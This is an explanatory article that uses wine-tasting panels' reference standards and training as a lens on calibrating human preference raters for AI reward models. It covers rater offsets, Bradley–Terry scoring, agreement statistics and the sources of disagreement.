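# Calibrating human preference raters with shared reference standards: lessons from wine-tasting panels for AI training data

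## How wine panels and AI preference raters work

Sensory science is the study of how people perceive food, drink and other products, and how to turn those perceptions into data. One of its main tools is the descriptive panel, a small trained group, often about a dozen people, who score the strength of named attributes in a sample without saying whether they like it. People mean different things by terms like "black pepper aroma", so wine scientists give panellists a reference standard, which is a fixed sample they smell to learn what the term means. With practice, the panellists come to score the same wine similarly.

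AI developers also rely on groups of people. They pay raters to pick the better of two chatbot answers, then use the picks to train the chatbot. Raters often disagree, and the wine scientists' method, calibration, might help. Calibration here means bringing people's use of terms and scales into line with a shared standard. For text, the counterpart of the jar of pepper would be an anchor example, which is a sample answer with an agreed label and the reason for it.

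Wine panellists' judgements of pepperiness can be checked against a chemical measurement. Herderich and co-authors identified the compound rotundone as a major source of the peppery smell of Shiraz, and found that panels' average "black pepper" scores closely followed its concentration in both grapes and wine. AI preference raters have no comparable chemical measurement for which answer is better. Even with pepper, agreement was incomplete, because about a fifth of the panellists could not smell rotundone at 4,000 nanograms per litre of plain water, while the others needed only 8.

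### Telling apart, describing, liking

Sensory scientists use separate tests to find out whether people can tell two products apart, how the products differ, and which one people like. The field's "central dogma," according to Lawless (2013) in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, is that the test must fit the question. The rules about who may sit on which panel follow from that principle.

A discrimination test checks whether people can tell two products apart. In the common triangle version, each person gets three coded samples, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, so a success rate clearly above that shows that at least some people notice a difference. Companies typically use 40 to 80 people, often their own employees.

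A descriptive panel's job is to describe the difference. According to Lawless, it typically has 8 to 12 members. They need a normal sense of taste and smell but don't have to buy or like the product, because they serve as "sensory meters of sorts". *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products* gives their usual training time as 10 to 120 hours, depending on how complex the product is. A panel that writes its own list of terms removes any that are vague or express liking or disliking.

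To measure how much people like a product, researchers look for a hundred or more consumers who use it regularly and have no training. The consumers either rate the product on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely" or take a paired preference test, where they try two products and choose the one they prefer.

Lawless is strict that researchers should not ask a trained panel whether it likes the wine, or ask consumers to score astringency, a word that panellists often have to learn from examples. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, think the restriction on consumers is too strict. They review a good deal of evidence that untrained people can describe products reliably with a suitable method, especially when their answers are averaged over a group. They do not dispute the rule against asking trained panels what they like. Training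 teaches people to set their own preferences aside and judge by specific criteria, and ten people could not represent a market anyway. They cite a study of olive oil in which most consumers' liking ran against the experts' quality ratings. These consumers liked the oil more when it had fusty, musty and rancid notes, which experts consider defects.

Rotundone, a peppery compound found in some red wines, shows how much detecting a flavor, naming it and preferring it can differ. In *Individual Differences in Thresholds and Consumer Preferences for Rotundone Added to Red Wine*, Gaby, Bakke and colleagues (2020) gave triangle tests to 109 people in Pennsylvania, and around 40% could not pick out the wine with added rotundone even at the highest dose. In focus groups, 25 red wine drinkers tasted wines rich in the compound. Many noticed something extra and described it as spicy, earthy, woody or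 biting, but very few called it peppery before the moderator brought up the word. In a separate preference test, 86 people chose between plain and spiked wine at six doses. At the three highest doses, 34 of them made the same choice every time, with 26 choosing the plain wine and 8 the spiked.

The eight apparent pepper lovers may have been guessing. A person who can't smell the pepper and guesses has a one-in-eight chance of picking the spiked glass three times in a row, so about eleven of 86 guessers would do so. A few people in the focus groups did like the spice, so the minority is probably real, but its size is unknown.

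Smelling a reference standard would presumably have taught the focus groups to say "peppery", but it may not have settled whether peppery is good. Smelling it might also have changed their preferences, since Gaby and colleagues cite French research in which more experienced wine drinkers were more likely to enjoy the pepper. That possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to train people before asking for their preferences.

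### What a preference label records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The system writes two answers for training. Answer A is short and uses a slightly loose comparison with waves in a bath. Answer B is longer and more exact, and uses the word "wavelength". A rater reads both and prefers A. The interface may also ask how strongly. Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the rater had to favor one answer. Developers then usually discard the strength and record only that A was preferred to B. This record is called a preference label. It is purely relative, as Lambert stresses, so both answers may be wrong.

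The rater made a holistic judgement, a single verdict on the whole item with no fixed rule for weighing its parts. Nobody asked the rater how clear or accurate A was. Ares and Varela similarly describe consumers as taking in a product as a whole and giving its characteristics different importance. The practical details also match the paired preference test. Lawless reports that most practitioners dislike a "no preference" option, and that they balance the serving order because people may favour whatever comes first.

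So the question put to raters is a question about liking, or close to it. The people are another matter. A consumer test recruits ordinary users and tells them as little as possible. Preference data for the best-known models comes from professional workforces, who get long instructions. In Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*|, 

a lecture from the same author's course, the public example is OpenAI's 2022 guidance for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT: pages on how to rank answers by whether they are helpful, truthful and harmless. To a sensory scientist this would look like a consumer's question put to a half-trained panel. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow the instructions or their own values, and another whether labels made at work carry over to the people who use the product.

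How closely rating resembles liking also varies. If answer B had given a false reason for why the sky is blue, a rater who caught the error would have been doing something closer to a panellist's job of spotting a fault in a wine. Many real comparisons involve both liking and fault-finding, and the label does not show how much each contributed.

### How choices become a score

Developers cannot have a person judge every answer that a system produces in training. They use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the AI system to write answers that score highly. The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

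P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. P depends only on the difference, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. When raters disagree about the same pair, the scores settle where the predicted share of raters choosing A matches the actual share.

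Of the 34 consistent wine drinkers, 26 chose the plain wine and 8 the spiked, so the formula puts the plain wine ln(26/8), or about 1.18 points, ahead. The gap would be the same if all 34 had wavered, each picking the plain wine about three times in four. The formula therefore can't distinguish a firm majority and a firm minority from a group that shares a mild preference. Lambert objects more broadly to using a single number, because it has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the rater's culture and the design of the interface.

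In 2026 human comparisons are one source of reward among several. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correct answers directly. They also use rubric rewards, in which a model grades an answer against a written list of criteria. They use comparisons when there is no right answer to check. Lambert's examples are which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Even for these questions AI models supply some of the labels, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Automatic checks have probably replaced human comparisons on many of the questions that raters would have agreed on most easily.

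The human data still in use is expensive. Lambert says a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts around six weeks. The early weeks are spent partly on calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the data from the early batches. Some effort to align raters therefore already exists, but developers rarely publish enough to show how well it works.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is how closely one person repeats their own judgement of an item, while consensus is how closely different people agree about it. Wine laboratories test reliability without telling assessors which samples are checks. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine's *Review document on sensory analysis of wine* (2015) suggests hiding three identical samples in a series of at least six, and a known test wine in every series. If an assessor gets the test wine wrong, the laboratory discards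 their other results from that session. After three misses in a row, the assessor returns to training. In *Using sensory and instrumental analysis to assess the impact of grape smoke exposure*, panel leaders dropped one panellist from each of two panels for inconsistency between repeat tastings. An AI developer could run a similar check by showing a rater an earlier pair of answers again with their order swapped.

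The simplest measure of either quantity is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two sets of judgements match. It works for choices but is too crude for scores on a scale, because it treats 7 against 8 as the same mismatch as 2 against 8. For scores, researchers often use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. But correlation can be high even when the scores differ. If one panellist gives three wines 3, 5 and 8 for pepper and another gives them 5, 7 and 10, the correlation is 1, although the two never gave the same wine the same score.

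Percentage agreement also flatters people who would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take two raters who each label the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 10 | 30 |

The two raters agree on 75 of 100 pairs. Rater 1 picks A 60% of the time and rater 2 picks it 55% of the time. If their choices were independent, they would both pick A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of cases and both pick B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so they would agree 51% of the time by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

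Correcting for chance agreement makes the most difference when one label is rare. If two raters each flag 5 answers in 100 as harmful and agree on 92 of the 100, kappa is only 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the base rates.

These figures don't show why people differ. Each of the 34 wine drinkers chose consistently across the three highest doses, but two picked at random would agree only 63% of the time.

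## Where raters' disagreement comes from and which part reference standards can remove

When two raters give the same chatbot answer 9 and 14 out of 20, they may disagree about the answer, or one of them may just mark everything low. Statisticians keep these possibilities apart by treating a score as a sum:

score = item value + rater offset + rater-by-item difference + random error

The item value is the average score the answer would get if every rater in the pool scored it many times, so it reflects only their average opinion. The rater offset is how far one person's scores run above or below everyone else's across all items. The rater-by-item difference is how much that person differs from the others on one answer, beyond what the offset explains. Unlike random error, this difference would recur if the person scored the answer again next week.

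Suppose the short explanation of why the sky is blue, which uses a comparison to waves in a bath, has an item value of 12. A harsh rater whose scores run 2 points low adds 1.5 because they love everyday comparisons, then takes off 0.5 after misreading a sentence. The score is 12 − 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 11, and nobody could work out these separate effects from the 11 alone.

To separate the parts of raters' disagreement, several raters have to score the same items, so that a harsh rater can be distinguished from one who happened to get poor answers. Some raters also have to score the same item twice, so that a lasting difference of opinion can be distinguished from a slip. Educational testers have a standard method, generalizability theory, which estimates the variance of each part and then predicts how dependable an average score would be with more raters or tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability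 in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and AI scores for writing tests. With two tasks and two raters, the resulting coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI, where 1 means perfectly dependable scores.

*Rating the Raters* (2026), which compares AI and human ratings of hate speech, uses a related model. It gives each rater a severity value and a further correction for each question. The AI raters seemed to need the correction, because they read the severe questions more literally than people did but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly, and a single severity value could not describe both differences.

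Public preference data rarely allow this kind of analysis. *Whose Gold?* (2026) could not use two well-known datasets to compare groups of annotators. In PRISM, a large collection of people's scored conversations with chatbots, no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. The measurements below therefore come from scattered studies, most of which measure only one or two parts of the disagreement.

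### Offsets cancel when one person compares

Suppose that, across a pool of raters, offsets have a variance of 4, rater-by-item differences a variance of 3 and random errors a variance of 3. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent quantities add. Different raters' scores for the same answer then have a variance of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so a typical rater is about 3.2 points from the average. A reference standard that fixes a point on the scale, so that everyone knows what a given pepper score smells like, mainly reduces the offsets. If training with it removed them completely, the variance would fall to 6 and the typical distance to about 2.4 points.

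Now let each rater compare answers A and B. Whatever a lenient rater adds to A, they also add to B:

gap = (value A − value B) + (offset − offset) + (difference A − difference B) + (error A − error B)

The offset cancels out of the gap. The last two parts enter once for each answer, so the variance of the gap is 2 × (3 + 3) = 12. Training that removed every offset beforehand would not change that variance.

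| | Before training | After training removes offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between raters who score one answer | 10 | 6 |
| Variance between raters in the gap between two answers | 12 | 12 |

Preference labels therefore don't contain the error that reference standards most easily fix. A developer who tested wine-style training by having raters score answers could see a large improvement and wrongly expect preference labels to improve too.

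Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, checked the same cancellation on real data. PRISM's raters score answers from 0 to 100, and Raj estimated an offset for each of 1,394 raters, along with a slope for how much the person stretches or squeezes the scale. Adjusting for both cut the typical error in predicting people's scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Adjusting for the offset alone gave most of that reduction, 7.46%. But the share of pairs in which the reward model favored the answer the person preferred stayed at 68.34%. Raj had proved that it must, because a correction that always keeps the higher score higher can't change which answer wins.

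Raj's figures also suggest that the worked example overstates how much of the error comes from offsets. The correction removed roughly a sixth of the squared error, compared with 40% in the example. The comparison is loose, since much of the remaining error in PRISM comes from the reward model's own mistakes.

A rater's overall harshness cancels only when the same person judges both answers. If a developer pairs one rater's score for A with another rater's score for B, the gap includes two different offsets, and its variance rises to 2 × 10 = 20. Harshness toward long answers alone is a rater-by-item difference, so it does not cancel even when one person judges both. A rater who stretches the scale still prefers the same answer, but will tend to report a stronger preference if the interface asks how much better it is.

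AI graders have offsets too, and checking their correlation with human scores may not reveal them. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that score essays, differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the total variance in scores. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, yet the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity also varied with essay quality, so subtracting a fixed number from each model's scores would not have removed all of the differences in severity.

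### Scores and choices from the same people

If offsets were the main problem with scores, people should agree much more when they choose between items instead. Two studies tested this by having the same people score and choose, and found different results.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Each belonged to a panel of five that judged 50 paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The specialists first scored every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs and could call a tie.

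Before scoring, the specialists looked at reference paintings that illustrated the points on the scale, and they could reopen them at any time. These paintings are about as close to a wine panel's reference standards as pictures allow. The specialists' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one specialist gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. The three panels saw different paintings, which could explain some of the spread in averages. It is less likely to explain the difference in how often specialists gave a 1 or a 5, because each set held a similar mix of good, medium and poor work. As far as Zhao and colleagues describe, the specialists did not practice with feedback until their scores converged. Looking at standards was not enough to make their scores agree, but the study doesn't test full panel training.

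To compare the two methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues converted each specialist's scores into choices, so a painting scored 4 counted as chosen over one scored 3. On the same pairs, all five specialists agreed 28.7% of the time using converted scores and 42.4% when they chose directly. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.306 for the converted scores and 0.373 for the direct choices.

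Offsets can't explain that improvement, because converting one person's scores into choices already cancels them. More likely, a five-point scale forces ties between paintings that a specialist can tell apart. Seeing both paintings at once also means people don't have to remember a standard, which may be why the advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration. Familiarity may also have helped, since the specialists always scored the paintings before choosing between them. The choices took the specialists about 108 hours, compared with 7 for the scores.

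Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found almost no advantage in asking raters to choose between answers instead of scoring them. They gave 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset published by Anthropic to 33 students on a graduate computer science course. Two students rated each pair, scoring both answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choosing between them. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The two students agreed on 54% of pairs when their scores were converted into choices and on 59% when they chose directly. Kappa was 0.38 and 0.40 respectively.

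The students also disagreed with themselves. A student's scores and choices gave the same verdict on only 60% of pairs, barely more often than the choices of two different students matched. The gap is somewhat wider in kappa, which here gives partial credit for near misses, at 0.50 within a student and 0.40 between students. If two students split over a pair because they valued different things, they should have split over it in both formats, but the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. A single disagreement is a noisy measure, so the correlation was likely to be low anyway, but a good part of the disagreement was probably momentary or caused by the format.

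Raters have habits when they choose between two options, just as they do when they use a scale. Among the painting specialists, the share of ties ranged from none to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with their colleagues. The share of wins for painting A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. Some of that may reflect which paintings were in position A. But a rater's lean toward the first option is an offset that doesn't cancel, because it helps only one side. Swapping the order reveals this bias, which reference standards would not do.

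### Different readings and different weights

The rater-by-item difference survives in a preference label, so whether standards can help preference raters depends on what causes it.

Some disagreement comes from differences in what raters can notice. A panellist who can't smell rotundone, the compound that makes some wines peppery, will score those wines too low for pepper however often they sniff the reference jar. A rater who knows little physics may also miss a false explanation of why the sky is blue, and an anchor example on another topic won't teach them the physics.

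People also read the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Testing whether raters repeat their own choices won't reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be consistent. Finding it takes interviews, or a statistical check on whether groups of raters respond differently to the same items. This is where reference standards could most obviously help preference labelling, because an anchor example could show raters what "helpful" is supposed to mean, as the jar of pepper shows tasters what "black pepper aroma" means.

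Even raters who see the same qualities and use the same words can want different things. A simple model gives each rater a weight for each attribute:

P(A over B) = logistic(sum of weight × attribute difference)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses a logistic curve to turn score gaps into probabilities. Suppose A leads B by 1 point on accuracy and trails by 2 on concision, and two raters agree on those figures. The first rater gives accuracy a weight of 2 and concision a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so this rater picks A 73% of the time. The second rater gives both attributes a weight of 1. The weighted sum is then 1 − 2 = −1, so this rater picks A 27% of the time.

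The two raters both choose A with probability 0.73 × 0.27 and both choose B with probability 0.27 × 0.73, so they agree about 39% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, even though the raters see identical attributes. If both raters used the same weights, either the first rater's or the second's, they would agree about 61% of the time. But they would usually pick A with the first rater's weights and B with the second's, so raising agreement doesn't settle which weights to use.

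Weighting differences reduce agreement most when each answer is better at something and the two overall scores are close. If A led by 3 points on accuracy instead of 1, the first rater would pick it 99% of the time and the second 73%, and they would agree about 73% of the time without either changing their weights.

In the four-part sum, a weighting difference shows up mostly as a rater-by-item difference, because a rater who values concision will consistently favor short answers. Raters can use a standard for "concise" to recognize a concise answer without changing how much they value concision. Anchor examples could shift the weights, since raters who see an accurate answer ranked above a short one can learn to put accuracy first, but they would be learning priorities chosen by whoever wrote the example.

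Zhao and colleagues asked about separate dimensions because of this problem. They argue that when experts give a single overall score, one may be thinking mainly of technique and another of mood, so they seem to disagree about a painting they see in much the same way.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fitted a model of this form to chatbot preferences. Participants compared two answers to a question of their own, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. The researchers described each pair by how the answers differed on about a dozen features, such as the number of headings and the relevance of the personal details, and estimated one set of weights for everybody. On 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people who were not in its training data. An AI judge asked directly got 59.6% right,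 close to the score from always guessing the more popular type of answer.

Shared weights capture some of what people want. We can't tell from the cases they miss how much weights vary from person to person, because a missing feature or a change of mind would produce the same errors.

### Lasting taste, chance and labels without a preference

The weighting example also shows how to separate lasting differences between raters from chance. A rater who picks A 73% of the time and judges the same pair twice will repeat their choice 61% of the time, as often as they would match another rater with the same weights. In general, if two raters choose A with probabilities p and q, and chance affects each choice independently, their average rate of agreement with themselves exceeds their rate of agreement with each other by exactly (p − q)². In the example, this is (0.73 − 0.27)², or about 0.21, which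 matches the drop from 61% to 39% apart from rounding.

A developer who had raters judge some pairs more than once could compare how often each rater agrees with their own earlier judgments and how often raters agree with each other. The difference is the most that aligning their preferences could add to agreement between raters. A shared standard can reduce the remaining disagreement only if it also makes each rater more consistent.

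Raters' agreement with their own earlier judgments can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again. They favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If raters with that level of self-agreement all had identical preferences, they would still agree with each other only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but the participants were judging answers to their own questions, which should be one of the easier cases for knowing what they prefer.

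The painting specialists were more consistent. Each judged 30 pairs twice and matched their first choice 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, although a repeat could come soon enough for them to remember that choice. A rough calculation that ignores ties suggests that five people with identical preferences, each only as consistent as the least consistent specialist, would have been unanimous on about half the pairs. The specialists were unanimous on 42.4%, so some of their disagreement probably came from lasting differences in preference.

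Wine researchers have tried to make the same separation for competition judges, who often score a wine differently when they unknowingly taste it again. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, examined the judges at a US competition for bias, discrimination ability and variation, to find which of these made a particular judge disagree with the rest. Bias corresponds to the offset, which an organizer could correct with arithmetic. If a judge can't tell the wines apart, the organizer needs better selection or training.

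*Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) separates personal taste from chance. Its model is a mixture, in which a score may express an opinion the judges share, an opinion peculiar to one judge, or only chance, and the model estimates how likely each of these is. The four-part sum instead treats every score as a combination of all its parts. The evidence comes from blind replicates, in which a judge is served the same wine again without knowing it. A judge who gives a wine silver both times while the others give it bronze looks idiosyncratic, while one who gives it gold and then no medal looks random. The model fitted the data far better than pure chance would (p < 0.001). Bodington also found that awards based on each judge's expected score would have differed from those based on the single score given on the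 day.

A later review, *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023), plots the correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair, and most lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Correlation ignores offsets, so these figures show how well the judges would agree if they were all equally harsh. If the judges are otherwise alike, the correlation between two of them equals V / (V + W), where V is the variance of the wines' item values and W is the combined variance of rater-by-item differences and random error. W is therefore a bit under half of V at a correlation of 0.7. At 0.3 it is more than twice V, which means that differences in taste and random error add more variance to the scores than differences between the wines do.

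A rater may also have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues use the survey-research term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives, perhaps to be cooperative, to a question on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's offer to help, made in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

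The researchers classed 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes and another 32% as constructed preferences, meaning opinions formed on the spot. One rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In the weighting model, that rater's weights changed between occasions. The result looks like random error, but clearer instructions about neutrality might reduce it. Instructions could not, however, give raters a real opinion about an exchange like "Hello". The percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges offered anything to prefer.

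In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases ratings toward leniency and doesn't just average out.

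Alternatively, harsh raters may look consistent just because of where they sit on the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points. Dropping the "inconsistent" people would then mostly remove lenient raters and shift the panel's average offset. The 18.6% shows that the choice of whom to drop matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. The figure also applies to scores, where offsets count in full, so it isn't an estimate for pairwise labels.

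### Which remedy reaches which source

Several of these problems can look alike in a single label, but they call for different treatment.

| Source of disagreement | Does it affect a pairwise label? | Remedy that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater offset: one person marks everything lower | No, if the same person judges both answers | Reference standards for points on the scale, or subtracting each rater's average when raters see comparable items |
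| Stretching or squeezing the scale | Not the choice, but it affects the reported strength | Reference standards at several points on the scale, or rescaling each rater's scores |
| Leaning toward the first answer | Yes | Showing pairs in both orders |
| Different meanings for the same word | Yes | Definitions, reference standards and anchor examples, with interviews to find the differences |
| Different ability to notice a quality or an error | Yes | Screening, specialist raters or fact-checking tools |
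| Weighting difference | Yes | A stated priority among attributes if the developer wants to impose one, or a separate model for each group of raters |
| Preference that shifts with the occasion | Yes | A more specific question, plus repeat judgements to find unstable pairs |
| No preference at all | Yes, as a forced guess | A "no preference" option, or leaving the pair out |
| Random slips | Yes | More raters per pair, repeat judgements and shorter sessions |

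## How a wine panel is trained on reference standards, and how far its scores converge

Reference standards can help panellists agree more closely on what a word means and how strong a smell must be to earn a given score. But panellists also pass a selection test, argue about words, practise on wines and hear how their scores compare with other people's. Any of these might reduce disagreement, so a developer who borrows only the standards can't count on the same reduction.

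### Who gets onto the panel

Part of a panel's agreement comes from rejecting unsuitable candidates. Philipp, Eder and colleagues (2020) report in *Aromatypicity of Austrian Pinot Blanc Wines* that 38 people attended their training courses and 12 passed. To qualify, a candidate had to pick the odd glass in at least eight of twelve triangle tests, six with a citrus smell added to wine and six with pear. Someone who guessed every time would have about a 2% chance of reaching eight. Ares and Varela cite a textbook estimate that 30% of volunteers aren't sensitive or reliable enough to join a panel.

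Screening addresses some differences in perception that no reference standard can fix. It covers only the smells tested, so a person who is good at identifying citrus and pear may still be unable to smell rotundone. Screening also makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret. If a developer drops the raters who disagree most with an answer key, the remaining raters will agree more even if nobody has learned anything.

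### Cutting down the words

The people who pass need a lexicon, a closed list of attributes that everyone on the panel will use. *Sensory Training in the Winery* (Ting, 2021) describes a small-scale way for wineries to build one. Everyone smells and tastes the wines alone and writes down every description that comes to mind. The group then pools the lists and deletes words like "great" and "terrible", because they express liking, and words like "round" and "masculine", because nobody could make a standard for them. If people have used different words for the same smell, the group agrees on a single word.

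The Wine Aroma Wheel, the best-known wine lexicon, came about in much the same way. Ann Noble and her colleagues at the University of California, Davis, developed it in the early 1980s for a committee of the American Society for Enology and Viticulture. According to Ting, they began with nearly every wine descriptor they could find in student laboratories, reviews and published papers. They removed the subjective ones and sent a questionnaire to about 100 wine professionals, 70 of whom replied. The first version appeared in 1984. In 1987 they dropped redundant and little-used terms and proposed a reference standard for each of the most specific remaining terms.

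The wheel has three rings. The broadest has twelve categories, which range from fruity and floral to chemical and microbiological, according to Scientific American's *What does this smell like?* Ting counts 119 terms in total, with 29 broader categories that group the specific ones. A panellist who can't decide between lemon and grapefruit can fall back on "citrus".

Brewers had worked out the principle earlier. In *Beer Flavour Terminology*, Meilgaard (1979) held that only a reference standard can adequately define a flavor term, and left out pairs like good/bad and balanced/unbalanced because brewery panels used them constantly but nobody could standardize them internationally. By that test, "balance", which matters a great deal in judgements of overall wine quality, has no adequate definition.

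Specific words help a winemaker choose the right treatment. Ting gives the example of "vegetal", which people use for the green-pepper smell of methoxypyrazines, the cabbage smell of mercaptans and the canned-bean smell of dimethyl sulfide. Each needs a different treatment, and airing the wine will not remove methoxypyrazines. Two tasters who both write "vegetal" may therefore have noticed different faults, much as two raters can both call an answer "helpful" for unrelated reasons.

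Official descriptions of wine can be just as imprecise. European law requires a sensory description for every wine with a protected designation of origin, and someone has to check bottles against it. Gomis-Bellmunt, Claret and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory evaluation of Protected Designation of origin Wines*, reviewed the descriptions of 37 types of wine from 11 such regions in Catalonia. They found "aromatic herbs", "forest herbs" and "wild herbs" used for the same attribute, along with ambiguous and even poetic terms. Thirty tasters from the Catalan wine trade helped them sort the list. The final list has six families of smell, such as floral and fruity, that panellists score for strength, and about 50 narrower terms that they only mark as present or absent. The researchers stopped trying to distinguish most flowers because the extra information wasn't worth the difficulty.

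A closed list of terms has drawbacks. According to ckbk's *Aroma Wheel*, an entry from the *Oxford Companion to Wine*, experienced tasters tend to develop their own terms, which may be just as precise as the wheel's. Ares and Varela are more concerned that panels often delete attributes that don't vary among the samples, even though these may still drive what consumers like. They also give a hypothetical example of two cups of the same espresso brewed with different foam. A trained panel, used to judging each attribute separately, might score the cups as equally bitter, while ordinary drinkers reject one as too bitter because the foam changes how it feels in the mouth.

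### Mixing a standard for each word

A reference standard must smell like the attribute as it occurs in wine, and other laboratories must be able to reproduce it. Gomis-Bellmunt and colleagues used commercial flavorings where they could and dissolved them in synthetic wine, because real wine differs between vintages and keeps changing in storage. For a panel that scored Chinese red wines, Yang, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Quantitative mining of wine aroma literature data for specification reuse*, used a similar base of 12% alcohol with 4 to 5 grams of tartaric acid per litre. They let each standard rest for 24 hours.

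The two teams' recipes for similar words look like this:

| Attribute | Catalan standards, per litre | Standards for the Chinese reds, per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Floral | 0.075 ml rose aroma, 0.025 ml jasmine, 0.015 ml orange blossom and 1 ml violet, mixed | 0.5 mg geraniol; separately, 0.1 mg linalool |
| Spicy | 125 ml of alcohol in which mixed pepper, clove, bay leaf and nutmeg had soaked for a week | 50 mg isoamyl alcohol |
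| Green or vegetal | 80 nanograms of a methoxypyrazine; separately, 15 mg 1-hexenol | 5 mg 1-hexanol |

The two laboratories' recipes for reference standards barely overlap. Gomis-Bellmunt and colleagues argue that one compound can't represent a whole family like floral, because it brings only one type of flower to mind. Training teaches panellists to match a word to their own laboratory's standard, which may differ from what anyone else means by the word. Panellists from the two laboratories could therefore each agree perfectly with their own colleagues about "spicy" and still mean different smells.

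The Catalan tasters ranked candidate mixtures for each family by how well they matched it, based on their memory of real wines, and suggested changes. The researchers kept remixing until at least 70% of the tasters were satisfied.

Gomis-Bellmunt and colleagues had the most trouble finding a reference standard for "mineral". They couldn't drop the word because it appears in the official descriptions of several of the wines. They tried stones, clays, gypsum and mineral-rich water, but none produced the smell that tasters expected. Earlier researchers had connected the word with things as different as wet stone, cabbage, citrus and shellfish. The team eventually adopted a mixture that another group had published. Panellists can learn to recognize that mixture and report it consistently, but their agreement would not show that they had established what "mineral" means. Raters trained on a developer's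 anchor example for a contested word might likewise agree without having established what the word means.

### Learning the smells and the scale

Panellists then have to recognize the standards without labels. Philipp and colleagues let their panel choose and compose the standards, using ingredients such as pear juice and lemons, and served them in glasses wrapped in foil to hide the color. They adjusted the standards until every panellist had identified each one blind several times. The training took nine 90-minute sessions.

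Gomis-Bellmunt and colleagues gave tasters unlimited time to memorize the smells and then tested them with coded vials. The tasters identified the narrower terms correctly 92% to 96% of the time. Participants did less well in an experiment by Lestringant and co-authors that Ting describes. Immediately after training on standards, experienced tasters averaged under 160 points out of 186, and consumers averaged about 120.

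A panel leader teaches the intensity scale by diluting the standards. In the Catalan scheme, the full-strength floral mixture stands for 10 on a ten-point scale, a quarter of that strength for 7 and an eighth for 3. Diluting the full-strength mixture to a quarter therefore lowers the score by three points, but halving the concentration again lowers it by four, which panellists could hardly guess without smelling the examples. After training, 97% of tasters scored the diluted standards to within about a point of their assigned values.

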